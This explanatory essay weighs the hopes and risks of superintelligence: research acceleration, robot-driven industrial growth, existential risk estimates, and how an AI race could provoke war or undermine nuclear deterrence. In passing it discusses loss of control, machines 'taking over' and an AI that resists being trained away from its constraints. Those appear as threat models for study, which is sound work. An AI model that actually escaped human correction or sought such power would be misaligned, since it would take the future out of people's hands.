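# Long-run hopes and risks from superintelligence: war, ecological catastrophe and expansion into space

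## The claim to be judged and the ideas it rests on

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. No such system exists yet. For about sixty years, some people have argued that humanity needs one to survive its other dangers, and others (sometimes the same people) have feared that it would be the end of humanity.

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, stated the hope most plainly. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good meant a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design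 a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

Good attached a condition to that last claim, which people who quote the passage usually leave out. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary maker James Barrat, includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good supposed that people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) had already written that such an explosion might lead to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race".

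Good changed his mind late in life, though hardly anyone knew. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, it asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony, and his assistant later gave a copy to Barrat. In it Good attributed his opening sentence to the Cold War and suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The evidence for this change of mind is a few lines in a private document that one author has published, and Good offered a reason more than an argument. He doubted that competing nations would ever meet his condition, but in those lines he did not withdraw the idea that such a machine could help with war or pollution.

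People who run the leading AI companies still express this hope. In his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that triumphs such as "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony" would eventually become commonplace (reprinted in Capital Brief). He also warned in the essay that scarce AI could become something "wars get fought over" (quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering). In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecast an effect of "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expects new sources of clean energy and perhaps an era in which resources no longer limit progress. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had spoken earlier that year of humanity travelling to the stars.

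These men lead companies that profit if people believe them. Dario Amodei, who leads the rival company Anthropic, acknowledged the problem in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), where he wrote that AI companies can come off like propagandists when they talk about benefits. But these men voice the fear too. Hassabis wants a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. In a December 2026 interview, Altman predicted a space elevator and also called for limits on AI that improves itself (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). His confidence that such self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high".

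### The basic terms

A phone can already beat the world chess champion. Superintelligence would have a similar lead over people in science, engineering, planning and persuasion as well. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do the intellectual work people do, at a competitive cost. Some writers use the term "superintelligence" more loosely. Goldman (2026), reporting on OpenAI's policy proposals, describes it as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans, by whatever margin.

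An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that kills hundreds of millions may not qualify if the survivors recover. A dictatorship that never ends may well qualify, even if it takes power without bloodshed.

Such a dictatorship would be a case of lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to ever change. Railway track width is a mild example. Once a country has laid its track at one width, it tends to keep it for generations, even if another would work better, because every train and depot depends on it.

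Dangers also differ in how they accumulate. Suppose a family lives on a flood plain where the chance of a ruinous flood is 1 per cent a year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. This is background risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in its present condition. The yearly chance of nuclear war is the standard example. Now suppose the family can move to higher ground, but only by a dangerous mountain road. They face the danger of the road once, however long they live at the other end. This is transition risk, and launching superintelligence would carry it. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the two "state risk" and "step risk".) The longer the family waits to move, the more flood risk they accumulate, but waiting may also give somebody time to repair the road.

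Much of the transition risk comes from the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. Employers face a small version of this problem. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will hang up on customers with difficult questions, which meets the target but defeats its purpose. Loss of control means that AI systems decide the future and humans can no longer correct them.

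### How a century of technology could fit into a decade

The hopes about energy and space need technology that does not exist, and at the usual pace much of it might take generations to develop. These hopes therefore depend a good deal on whether AI could speed up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue most explicitly that it could, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI able to do research would, more likely than not, bring a century of technological progress in ten years or less.

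Their argument begins with growth rates. The world's supply of researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year, and AI was growing far faster when they wrote. Each year, developers used about 4.5 times as much computing power in their largest training runs as the year before, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold. Together, on their estimate, these trends made a model of fixed ability about ten times cheaper to run each year. Companies were also expanding their supply of chips for running models about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying ten by 2.5, the number of AI "researchers" of a given quality could grow 25-fold every year.

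While AI does only a small part of the world's research, this rate has little effect on the total. That changes at what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, when AI contributes as much research thinking as all human researchers together. From then on, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution. They think parity is likely within two decades and possible much sooner. In their conservative scenario, power shortages have ended the growth of training runs by parity, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year, which still multiplies it by about ten million over a decade.

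Ten million times the thinking would not produce ten million times the progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and the easy discoveries go first. The model that MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow from growth economics allows for both:

rate of technological progress = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below one because of the duplication, and the negative exponent on A means that each further advance takes more work. To make progress ten times faster at once, S must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. Over ten years the two requirements multiply to roughly 600. The conservative scenario supplies ten million, which in the model buys more than three hundred years of progress. (Elsewhere in the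 paper the low-end figure is ten billion, but the argument needs only the smaller one.)

With a margin that wide, mistakes about the growth rates hardly matter, but the result depends heavily on the equation. Its exponents come from data since 1930, during which time effective research effort rose about twentyfold, and the argument applies them to a ten-millionfold rise. Research also needs laboratories, some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and some, such as drug trials, can't be rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and reanalyse old data. They raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold to allow for physical limits, and the conservative scenario still easily exceeds it.

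MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a more serious difficulty in a footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. If extra researchers first take on the work that can be done in parallel, more and more of what remains has to be done in sequence, and progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-millionfold increase in effort would then yield productivity growth of 19.6 per cent a year, not far above the 15 per cent that counts as a tenfold speed-up, even before accounting for discoveries getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that on these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear". Progress would still accelerate greatly, but whether a full century of it would fit into a decade depends on how progress scales with research effort, which nobody has observed anywhere near this range.

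MacAskill and Moorhouse's faster scenario depends on AI improving its own software without new chips. This feedback may not sustain itself. The first good photocopier presumably helped engineers design the next one, but the effect died out almost immediately. For AI software to keep improving this way, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model the process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They expect a substantial but bounded speed-up, with a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth of AI progress in the period they consider.

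Another reason for caution about the hopes in particular is that the "century" is an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that it could happen with no progress in medicine, given enough in mathematics, computing and subjects well suited to simulation. Restoring a forest or testing a spacecraft takes a lot of slow physical work, so a century of average progress might bring much less than a century of progress in the fields those hopes need.

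People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. If the events of the last hundred years had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. New weapons would arrive sooner, just as new medicines would, and governments would have a tenth of the time to deal with them.

### Robots that build robots

Research produces designs that still have to be built. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical output once AI and robots can build more robots and factories with little human labour. At present, a new factory is little use without more workers. If robots can do the work, factories can make the workers too, and each round of growth makes the next one larger.

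In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if robots and computer chips replaced human workers. He starts from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be this fast mainly because a robot economy could reinvest far more of its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. The returns on investment would also be high. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

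The start would be slower, since the world has few capable robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest eventual doubling times of a few years or even months. They mention that fruit flies can double their mass in under a week as a hint of what self-copying machinery might one day do, but they don't predict that it will grow that fast.

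All this assumes AI and robots that can do nearly every industrial job. Binder argues that if one task in twenty still needed humans, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, because workers from the other nineteen could move to that task. That seems right if they can learn it quickly. The method has a good record in ordinary conditions. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But nobody has tested it on an economy that runs without human labour.

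Binder also accepts that regulation would slow the build-out, but argues that no ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer. This may be true, but it is a political judgement, and the tables provide no evidence for it. Habit also slows change. In an August 2026 interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) presents in Chinese, Altman admitted that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected AI to reshape the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated economic and human inertia. Binder considers a few years' delay negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI arrives, though it could matter more to a government with ten years to prepare.

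### Where AI stands, and what to compare

As of December 2026, AI has some of the abilities that these arguments require. AI systems prove long-standing open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the companies that develop them. They are so good at breaking into computers that, as Binder recounts, the US government briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its release. They are less capable at physical work. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes but are still some way from running a factory. Binder also found AI agents still clumsy at managing a small shop. Experts disagree about how close AI is to AGI. In August Binder thought current systems "not close to AGI", while Hassabis expects AGI in "a few short years".

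Suppose that superintelligence is possible and that launching it would be dangerous. Deciding how much danger to accept is like the choice facing the family on the flood plain. Say the mountain road carries a 10 per cent chance of death (the figures are invented). Taking it would be mad if their house never flooded, but it may be sensible when the house has a 40 per cent chance of ruin over fifty years. If the new ground floods one year in a thousand, moving reduces their total danger over the fifty years to about 14 per cent. If it floods as often as the old ground, moving raises the danger to about 46 per cent.

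In the same way, anyone judging superintelligence should compare a world that has it with a realistic world that does not. The world without it would still have nuclear weapons and environmental damage, and estimates of the danger they pose vary widely. Bostrom likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. But the world without superintelligence can still reduce its dangers by other means, including treaties and more limited AI, and it can build superintelligence later. A realistic world with superintelligence is one in which competing companies and governments built it, perhaps in a hurry, and that world may or may not be safer.

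## Estimating the danger that remains without superintelligence

The case for superintelligence depends on how much danger it would remove. Nobody can measure that danger directly, since humanity has never gone extinct and nobody has fought an all-out nuclear war. Estimates are therefore judgements, and those for dangers other than AI differ more than fiftyfold.

### Ord's estimates and the forecasting tournament

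The best-known figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each, and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. Ord surveyed the science on each risk and then used his own judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are not completely objective and show only the right order of magnitude.

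Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which is more than half of his one in six total. Anyone who cites the full figure as the danger superintelligence would remove is therefore including the danger of building it. Without AI, roughly 7 per cent remains, about half of it from engineered pandemics.

Nearly four years after the book came out, Ord reassessed these risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, giving directions of change but no new percentages. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Countries had cut emissions below the worst of the standard scenarios, on which many of the direst predictions rest. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The likely range went from 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance of more, to 2.5 to 4°C, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 5°C.

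He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was close to expiring and could not be extended again, and he expected arsenals to grow after decades of decline. He reported both good and bad news on pandemics. Researchers had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, and new methods of genetic sequencing might detect an unknown disease early. But scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and language models could enable more people to build a biological weapon. Those models would not need to be superintelligent, so a world without superintelligence would still face that danger.

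The other main source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Both groups made forecasts, argued over them in teams for months and wrote down their reasons. Since nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the others' forecasts.

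According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the superforecasters' figures with Ord's, and the table below draws mainly on her comparison.

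| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| All causes, including AI | 16.7% | 9.05% | 1% |

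The columns do not measure quite the same thing. Ord's existential catastrophes include a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, and his century runs to 2120. Even so, the gap is enormous. The superforecasters' extinction figures for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.09 per cent, against Ord's 7 per cent for everything except AI. (Their 1 per cent total is larger than the sum of its parts, even with AI, because the organisers asked about it separately.)

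As an invented example, suppose that launching superintelligence carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction and removed every other danger. On Ord's figures, the launch would cut the century's danger from about 7 per cent to 1 per cent. On the superforecasters' figures, it would multiply the danger by eleven, and the world's present dangers would take nearly nine hundred years to add up to 1 per cent.

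It is hard to say whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about extinction is common. Half the experts dropped out, and perhaps the more worried ones stayed. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks, which might count in favour of the low numbers. But the superforecasters did better at this because they predicted one another well, and they are a small group who often talk.

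The wording of the questions may also greatly affect the estimates. In the institute's survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages. Experts have probably thought about these risks enough that wording affects their estimates less, though how much less is unknown.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views by arguing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well. Accuracy on such questions may be a poor guide to accuracy about the year 2100. The forecasts are also getting old, since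 participants last changed them in October 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine but a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Disasters that humanity would survive

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about fifty times as likely as extinction by nuclear war. The experts gave higher figures, 8 per cent for catastrophe and 0.55 per cent for extinction, but they too thought humanity would probably survive such a war. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill people in countries that took no part in it, on remote islands and in places with stored food. Ord knew of no scientific account of how all-out war with current arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would end civilisation for good. The main way either might happen is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. Much of the forecasters'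 disagreement came from uncertainty about how bad a nuclear winter would be.

Climate change ranks low as a cause of extinction for a similar reason. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, notes that the scenarios that might threaten human survival involve 10 to 20°C of warming, and that even burning all the fossil fuel on Earth might not cause that much. Far less warming can ruin harvests and drive people from their homes.

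Disasters that humanity would survive may be a larger threat to people alive today than extinction. A 4 per cent chance that at least 800 million people die means at least 32 million expected deaths, while a 0.074 per cent chance that all eight billion die means about 6 million. Preventing nuclear war would be an enormous benefit even if such a war could not cause extinction.

Extinction is treated separately because it would also prevent later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everybody would be many times worse than one that kills 99 per cent of humanity, because it would also end everything that might have followed. A war whose survivors never rebuild would fall between these two. The tournament's figures leave out that possibility because its questions measured only deaths.

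### Why the value of survival depends on the danger ending

Many people who think extinction risk is high conclude that reducing it is astronomically important. Thorstad argues that high risk makes reducing it less important, unless the danger is temporary. He starts from a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r, for ever. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Multiplying the value of each century by the chance of surviving it, and adding these up, gives

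value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 per cent a century and v is the value of a single century, the whole future is worth only 4v. Suppose somebody removes this century's risk entirely and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity then gets this century for certain and starts the next with a future still worth 4v, which makes 5v in total, a gain of only v.

Removing this century's risk adds v to the value of the future, whatever the level of risk. At 2 per cent a century, for example, it raises that value from 49v to 50v. When the risk is lower, there is less danger to remove but a longer expected future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly.

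Reducing risk this century is worth much more if the high risk is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Once humanity is through this century, the rest of the future is worth 999v. Removing this century's risk raises the value of the future from 800v to 1,000v, a gain of 200v, compared with v in the earlier case. Thorstad calls the assumption that risk will fall in this way the "time of perils hypothesis", after the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that many civilisations might pass through a dangerous period between gaining powerful technology and learning to limit its use.

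The dangerous period also has to be short. If the 20 per cent risk lasts for ten centuries, removing the first century's risk adds about 28v, and if it lasts for fifty, the gain falls back to about v. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day of a weekend with one who has that chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive Saturday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the first day, so they would do better to enjoy the time left. If the risk after the dangerous period is 1 per cent a century instead of 0.1 per cent, a gain of 200v shrinks to 20v.

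The argument has weak points. Nobody knows whether the danger will end, and even a modest chance that it will matters. If there is a one in ten chance that risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20 per cent, removing this century's risk is worth about 21v on average. Later centuries might also be worth more than this one. Thorstad calculates that if a civilisation settled space in every direction, so that its value grew with the cube of time, removing a 20 per cent risk would add about 600v even if the danger never fell. He doubts that expansion would start soon enough or continue steadily enough, and at 20 per cent a century only about one civilisation in nine lasts ten centuries. The great value that people place on survival therefore depends on the future either becoming much safer or growing very rapidly in value.

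Pessimists think the danger is high because technology has made people powerful. Technology will presumably keep doing so, so it is unclear why the danger would end. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will also grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how that would happen. He argues that even uniting all nations would reduce the danger only to a limited extent. Many governments are already responsible for at least a twentieth of the world's people, so a world government would have at most about twenty times as much reason as they do to care about extinction.

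### Growing wealth as a way out

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) offers a more definite mechanism. Economists have proposed that pollution follows a Kuznets curve, rising as a poor country industrialises and then falling once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about another car. Aschenbrenner suggests that the risk of extinction might follow the same path. Safety is a luxury because, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more worth protecting.

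The version that he later wrote with Philip Trammell is clearer about what drives the danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and x is the share they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

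δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are constants. Their illustration sets α at 1 and β at 2. Suppose technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, the risk doubles too. If they keep consumption where it was, x halves, and the risk becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half of what it was. Better technology is dangerous in itself, yet it makes a safer world affordable.

Whether people would choose the safer world depends on how fast extra consumption loses its appeal, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call γ. If γ is above 1, an ideal planner eventually cuts the risk so quickly that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly or levels off above zero, and catastrophe eventually happens. They set γ to 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. In their simulation, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance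 of avoiding catastrophe for good. Neither result is a forecast, because they assumed a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent a century, and chose some of the other numbers to make the curve easy to see.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that a world that froze its technology would keep today's background risk for ever, and that any constant risk, however small, eventually produces a catastrophe. But how long that takes depends on the size of the risk. At 0.1 per cent a year, the average wait is a thousand years. At the rate implied by the superforecasters' figures for dangers other than AI, it is more than 80,000 years, which leaves plenty of time to look for a safer way forward. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

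Thorstad criticised the 2020 model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists worry about technology. The later model largely avoids this problem, but his other objections still apply. Spending on safety does not always reduce danger, because protective technology can be dangerous too. A system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing one is a bad idea. Safety is also a global public good. A country that gives up income to make the world safer bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so countries will do too little.

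Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology speeds up, and faster growth reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a lack of coordination could keep the risk from ever falling. Rivalry is perhaps the hardest case. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant argued that fear of conquest can push countries into dangerous weapons programmes no matter how rich they are.

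Recent experience gives the theory little support. Ord found that Britain and the United States, both very rich, spent disappointingly little on defence against future pandemics even after Covid. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace, stopped funding it. A few years are weak evidence about a trend that might take a century, but so far the trend does not seem to have begun.

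The growth argument also applies less well to superintelligence than to nuclear weapons. It works best for background risk, where faster growth shortens the time spent in danger. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that faster growth could raise the total danger, lower it or leave it unchanged. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster and nobody takes precautions, inventing things sooner doesn't change the total danger, and only ceasing to invent them reduces it.

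### Superintelligence as a way out

Wealth and wisdom would reduce the danger slowly, if at all, while superintelligence might do so within decades. That difference matters a great deal if the dangerous period has to be short. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote, referring to Bostrom's idea that AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. He does not try to refute it, so his case against a temporary period of danger does not rule out superintelligence as a way to end that period.

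His general doubt still applies, because past technology removed some dangers and created others, and a superintelligence that could design a vaccine in a day could presumably design a plague as well. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy in nature that threatens the existence of the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while humans have lasted about 300,000 and already face dangers of their own making. Klotz expects even a well-aligned AI to inherit the problem.

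The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weak evidence. Klotz picks some of the longest-lived lineages on Earth, but most other unintelligent species have died out, and humans have not. One intelligent species is also too small a sample to show what intelligence usually leads to. But he is right that alignment would not be enough, because an AI that did what its makers wanted would still be dangerous if they wanted to win a war.

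For superintelligence to end the danger, the world would first have to survive its launch. Someone would then have to keep using it to stop everyone else from building catastrophic weapons, which would take great power over other people. In Thorstad's simple model, permanently cutting the risk from 20 per cent a century to 2 per cent raises the value of the future from 4v to 49v, and cutting it to 0.2 per cent raises it to 499v. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last two percentage points of risk, so a superintelligence that prevented nuclear war but left the risk from engineered pandemics at Ord's estimate of 3.3 per cent a century would miss most of it.

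## Judging the hope that superintelligence would prevent war

Whether superintelligence could prevent war depends on why countries fight. War kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides would do better to settle beforehand on roughly the outcome they expect from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what prevents such agreements.

Suppose two countries want a province that is worth 100 to each of them. Country A would win a war with a probability of 70 per cent, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. On average, A would get 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and B would get 30 − 10 = 20. If they divide the province so that A gets anything between 60 and 80, both do better than by fighting. That range is 20 wide, equal to their combined losses from the fighting. So the fact that one side wanted the land and expected to win isn't enough to explain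 a war.

Fearon, a political scientist, thought sensible leaders could fail to reach such a deal for two main reasons. They have secrets and can gain by lying about them, and they cannot make binding promises. He also considered a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided, but found it less convincing.

### What AI could do about the causes of war

In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to far more than 100 per cent, which left little room for a deal over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't just tell the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe it and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

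An AI that forecast wars well might have warned the Russians using evidence they already had. It could perhaps do more as a mediator. Both governments could show their secret plans to an AI they trusted, and it would reveal only the odds or a proposed settlement. They could then wipe its memory, which they couldn't do with a human mediator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise hopes for AI tools that help people make deals and coordinate far better. But a mediator knows only what the parties show it, and a government with a weak army could supply false files. Both sides would also have to trust a machine built by one of them or by a third country.

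Bluffing is a related problem. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. AI that could tell a real threat from a bluff would make such warnings useful. But AI could also help governments bluff better, and nobody knows which ability would improve faster.

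Fearon illustrates the problem of promises with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. AI could do part of the sheriff's job. Governments often resist arms inspections because inspectors may learn other secrets. An AI inspector could watch satellite pictures, factory records and sensors day and night and report only violations. This would make cheating easier to catch, but somebody would still have to punish it. An AI strong enough to punish a great power would amount to a world government.

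Fearon's example of a prize that can't be divided is the throne of Spain, which only one prince can occupy. He doubted that such prizes cause many wars, because countries can pay each other off, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes also lead to war because neither side can trust the other's promises. Two claimants to the throne would both do better by tossing a coin than by fighting, but the loser would still have an army and could break the agreement.

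Abundance should help with some disputes. If AI made energy and food very cheap, oil fields and farmland would be less worth fighting for, and richer countries would have more to lose in a war. But there would still be only one Jerusalem, and only one country could be the most powerful in the world. Great powers compete largely over rank and security, which would stay scarce however rich everyone became.

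Fearon set aside two other causes of war, irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Good advice from AI might restrain irrational leaders, if they listened. Robot armies would probably make self-interested leaders more dangerous, because a ruler who sends machines to fight answers to fewer grieving families. Lowering the costs of war also narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. If robots cut each side's cost from 10 to 1 in the example above, that range shrinks from 20 to 2.

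### How the race to build it could start a war

All these benefits depend on superintelligence already existing and both sides being able to use it. The years before that look much more dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to that period.

Secrets would be harder to uncover. Satellites can count tanks and show a data centre's size, but they can't show what algorithms run inside, and AI companies may keep their best models to themselves for longer. Spies could uncover some of this. The essay favours more openness but notes that it could backfire, since a government that learned how far behind it was might panic. Countries also couldn't safely reveal some of the new weapons. If AI finds a way into a rival's military computers, the rival will close it as soon as it finds out, so a country could, like Japan in 1904,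 be much stronger than it looks and have no safe way to prove it.

Superintelligence would make it harder for states to rely on each other's promises. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, the dispute is over something worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. A can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting now. B expects to have superintelligence next year, and could then take everything with little damage to itself. B would gladly promise A half for ever, because B would also get only 30 from a war today. But next year nothing will force B to keep that promise. A has to choose between 30 now and B's goodwill later, and it may well attack. Fearon argues that preventive wars between rational states come from this inability to make a binding promise and not from the shift in power itself.

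This means a war could start even though neither side wants one and B has no plans for conquest. As the essay points out, A need not object to superintelligence itself. If B could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave A alone, A would much prefer that to a nuclear war.

How likely this is depends on how large and fast the shift would be. The essay gives one writer's judgement that a country which built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, meaning that nobody else could check what it did. If the shift took twenty years instead of one, the two countries could make a series of smaller deals, and for most of that time A would still be strong enough to make B keep them.

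The essay suggests two ways of making promises binding. The first is better lie detection, which could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty when they sign it. But a sincere leader could later change his mind or lose office. The second is to build the superintelligence so that it refuses to help its own country subjugate others. This seems more promising because it would also bind later leaders. Before the AI became too powerful to resist, however, rivals would need proof that it had this trait and that its owners couldn't train it away.

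A further danger comes from weapons that reward whoever uses them first. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and p₂ its chance if B does. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of war to A and B, as shares of what is at stake. Fearon shows that a peaceful division can hold only if

p₁ − p₂ < c₁ + c₂

Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 70 per cent of the time and that war costs each side 10 per cent of the stakes. Striking first rather than second then raises a country's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, while the combined cost of war is only 20 per cent of the stakes. Each country would need at least 60 per cent of the prize to give up the chance of a surprise attack, so no division could satisfy both. Nuclear weapons help keep the peace by making the cost of war enormous, since a country that strikes first expects to lose its own cities in retaliation. A technology that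 let the attacker escape retaliation would reduce that cost and increase the advantage of striking first.

### Whether AI could end nuclear deterrence

Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* argues that this fear of retaliation has played a critical part in the long peace since 1945, and suggests that without it NATO might now be at war with Russia over Ukraine. The essay argues that giving up superintelligence would be as great a mistake as giving up the bomb. But nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because several countries have nuclear weapons and none can disarm the others. The first country to build superintelligence might have no equal, so the comparison is at least as good a reason to worry about superintelligence as to pursue it.

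Deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might let a country remove a rival's second strike. The country could find and destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks through which its leaders send the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever weapons the rival had left. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will soon make any of these methods reliable enough for a country to risk its survival on.

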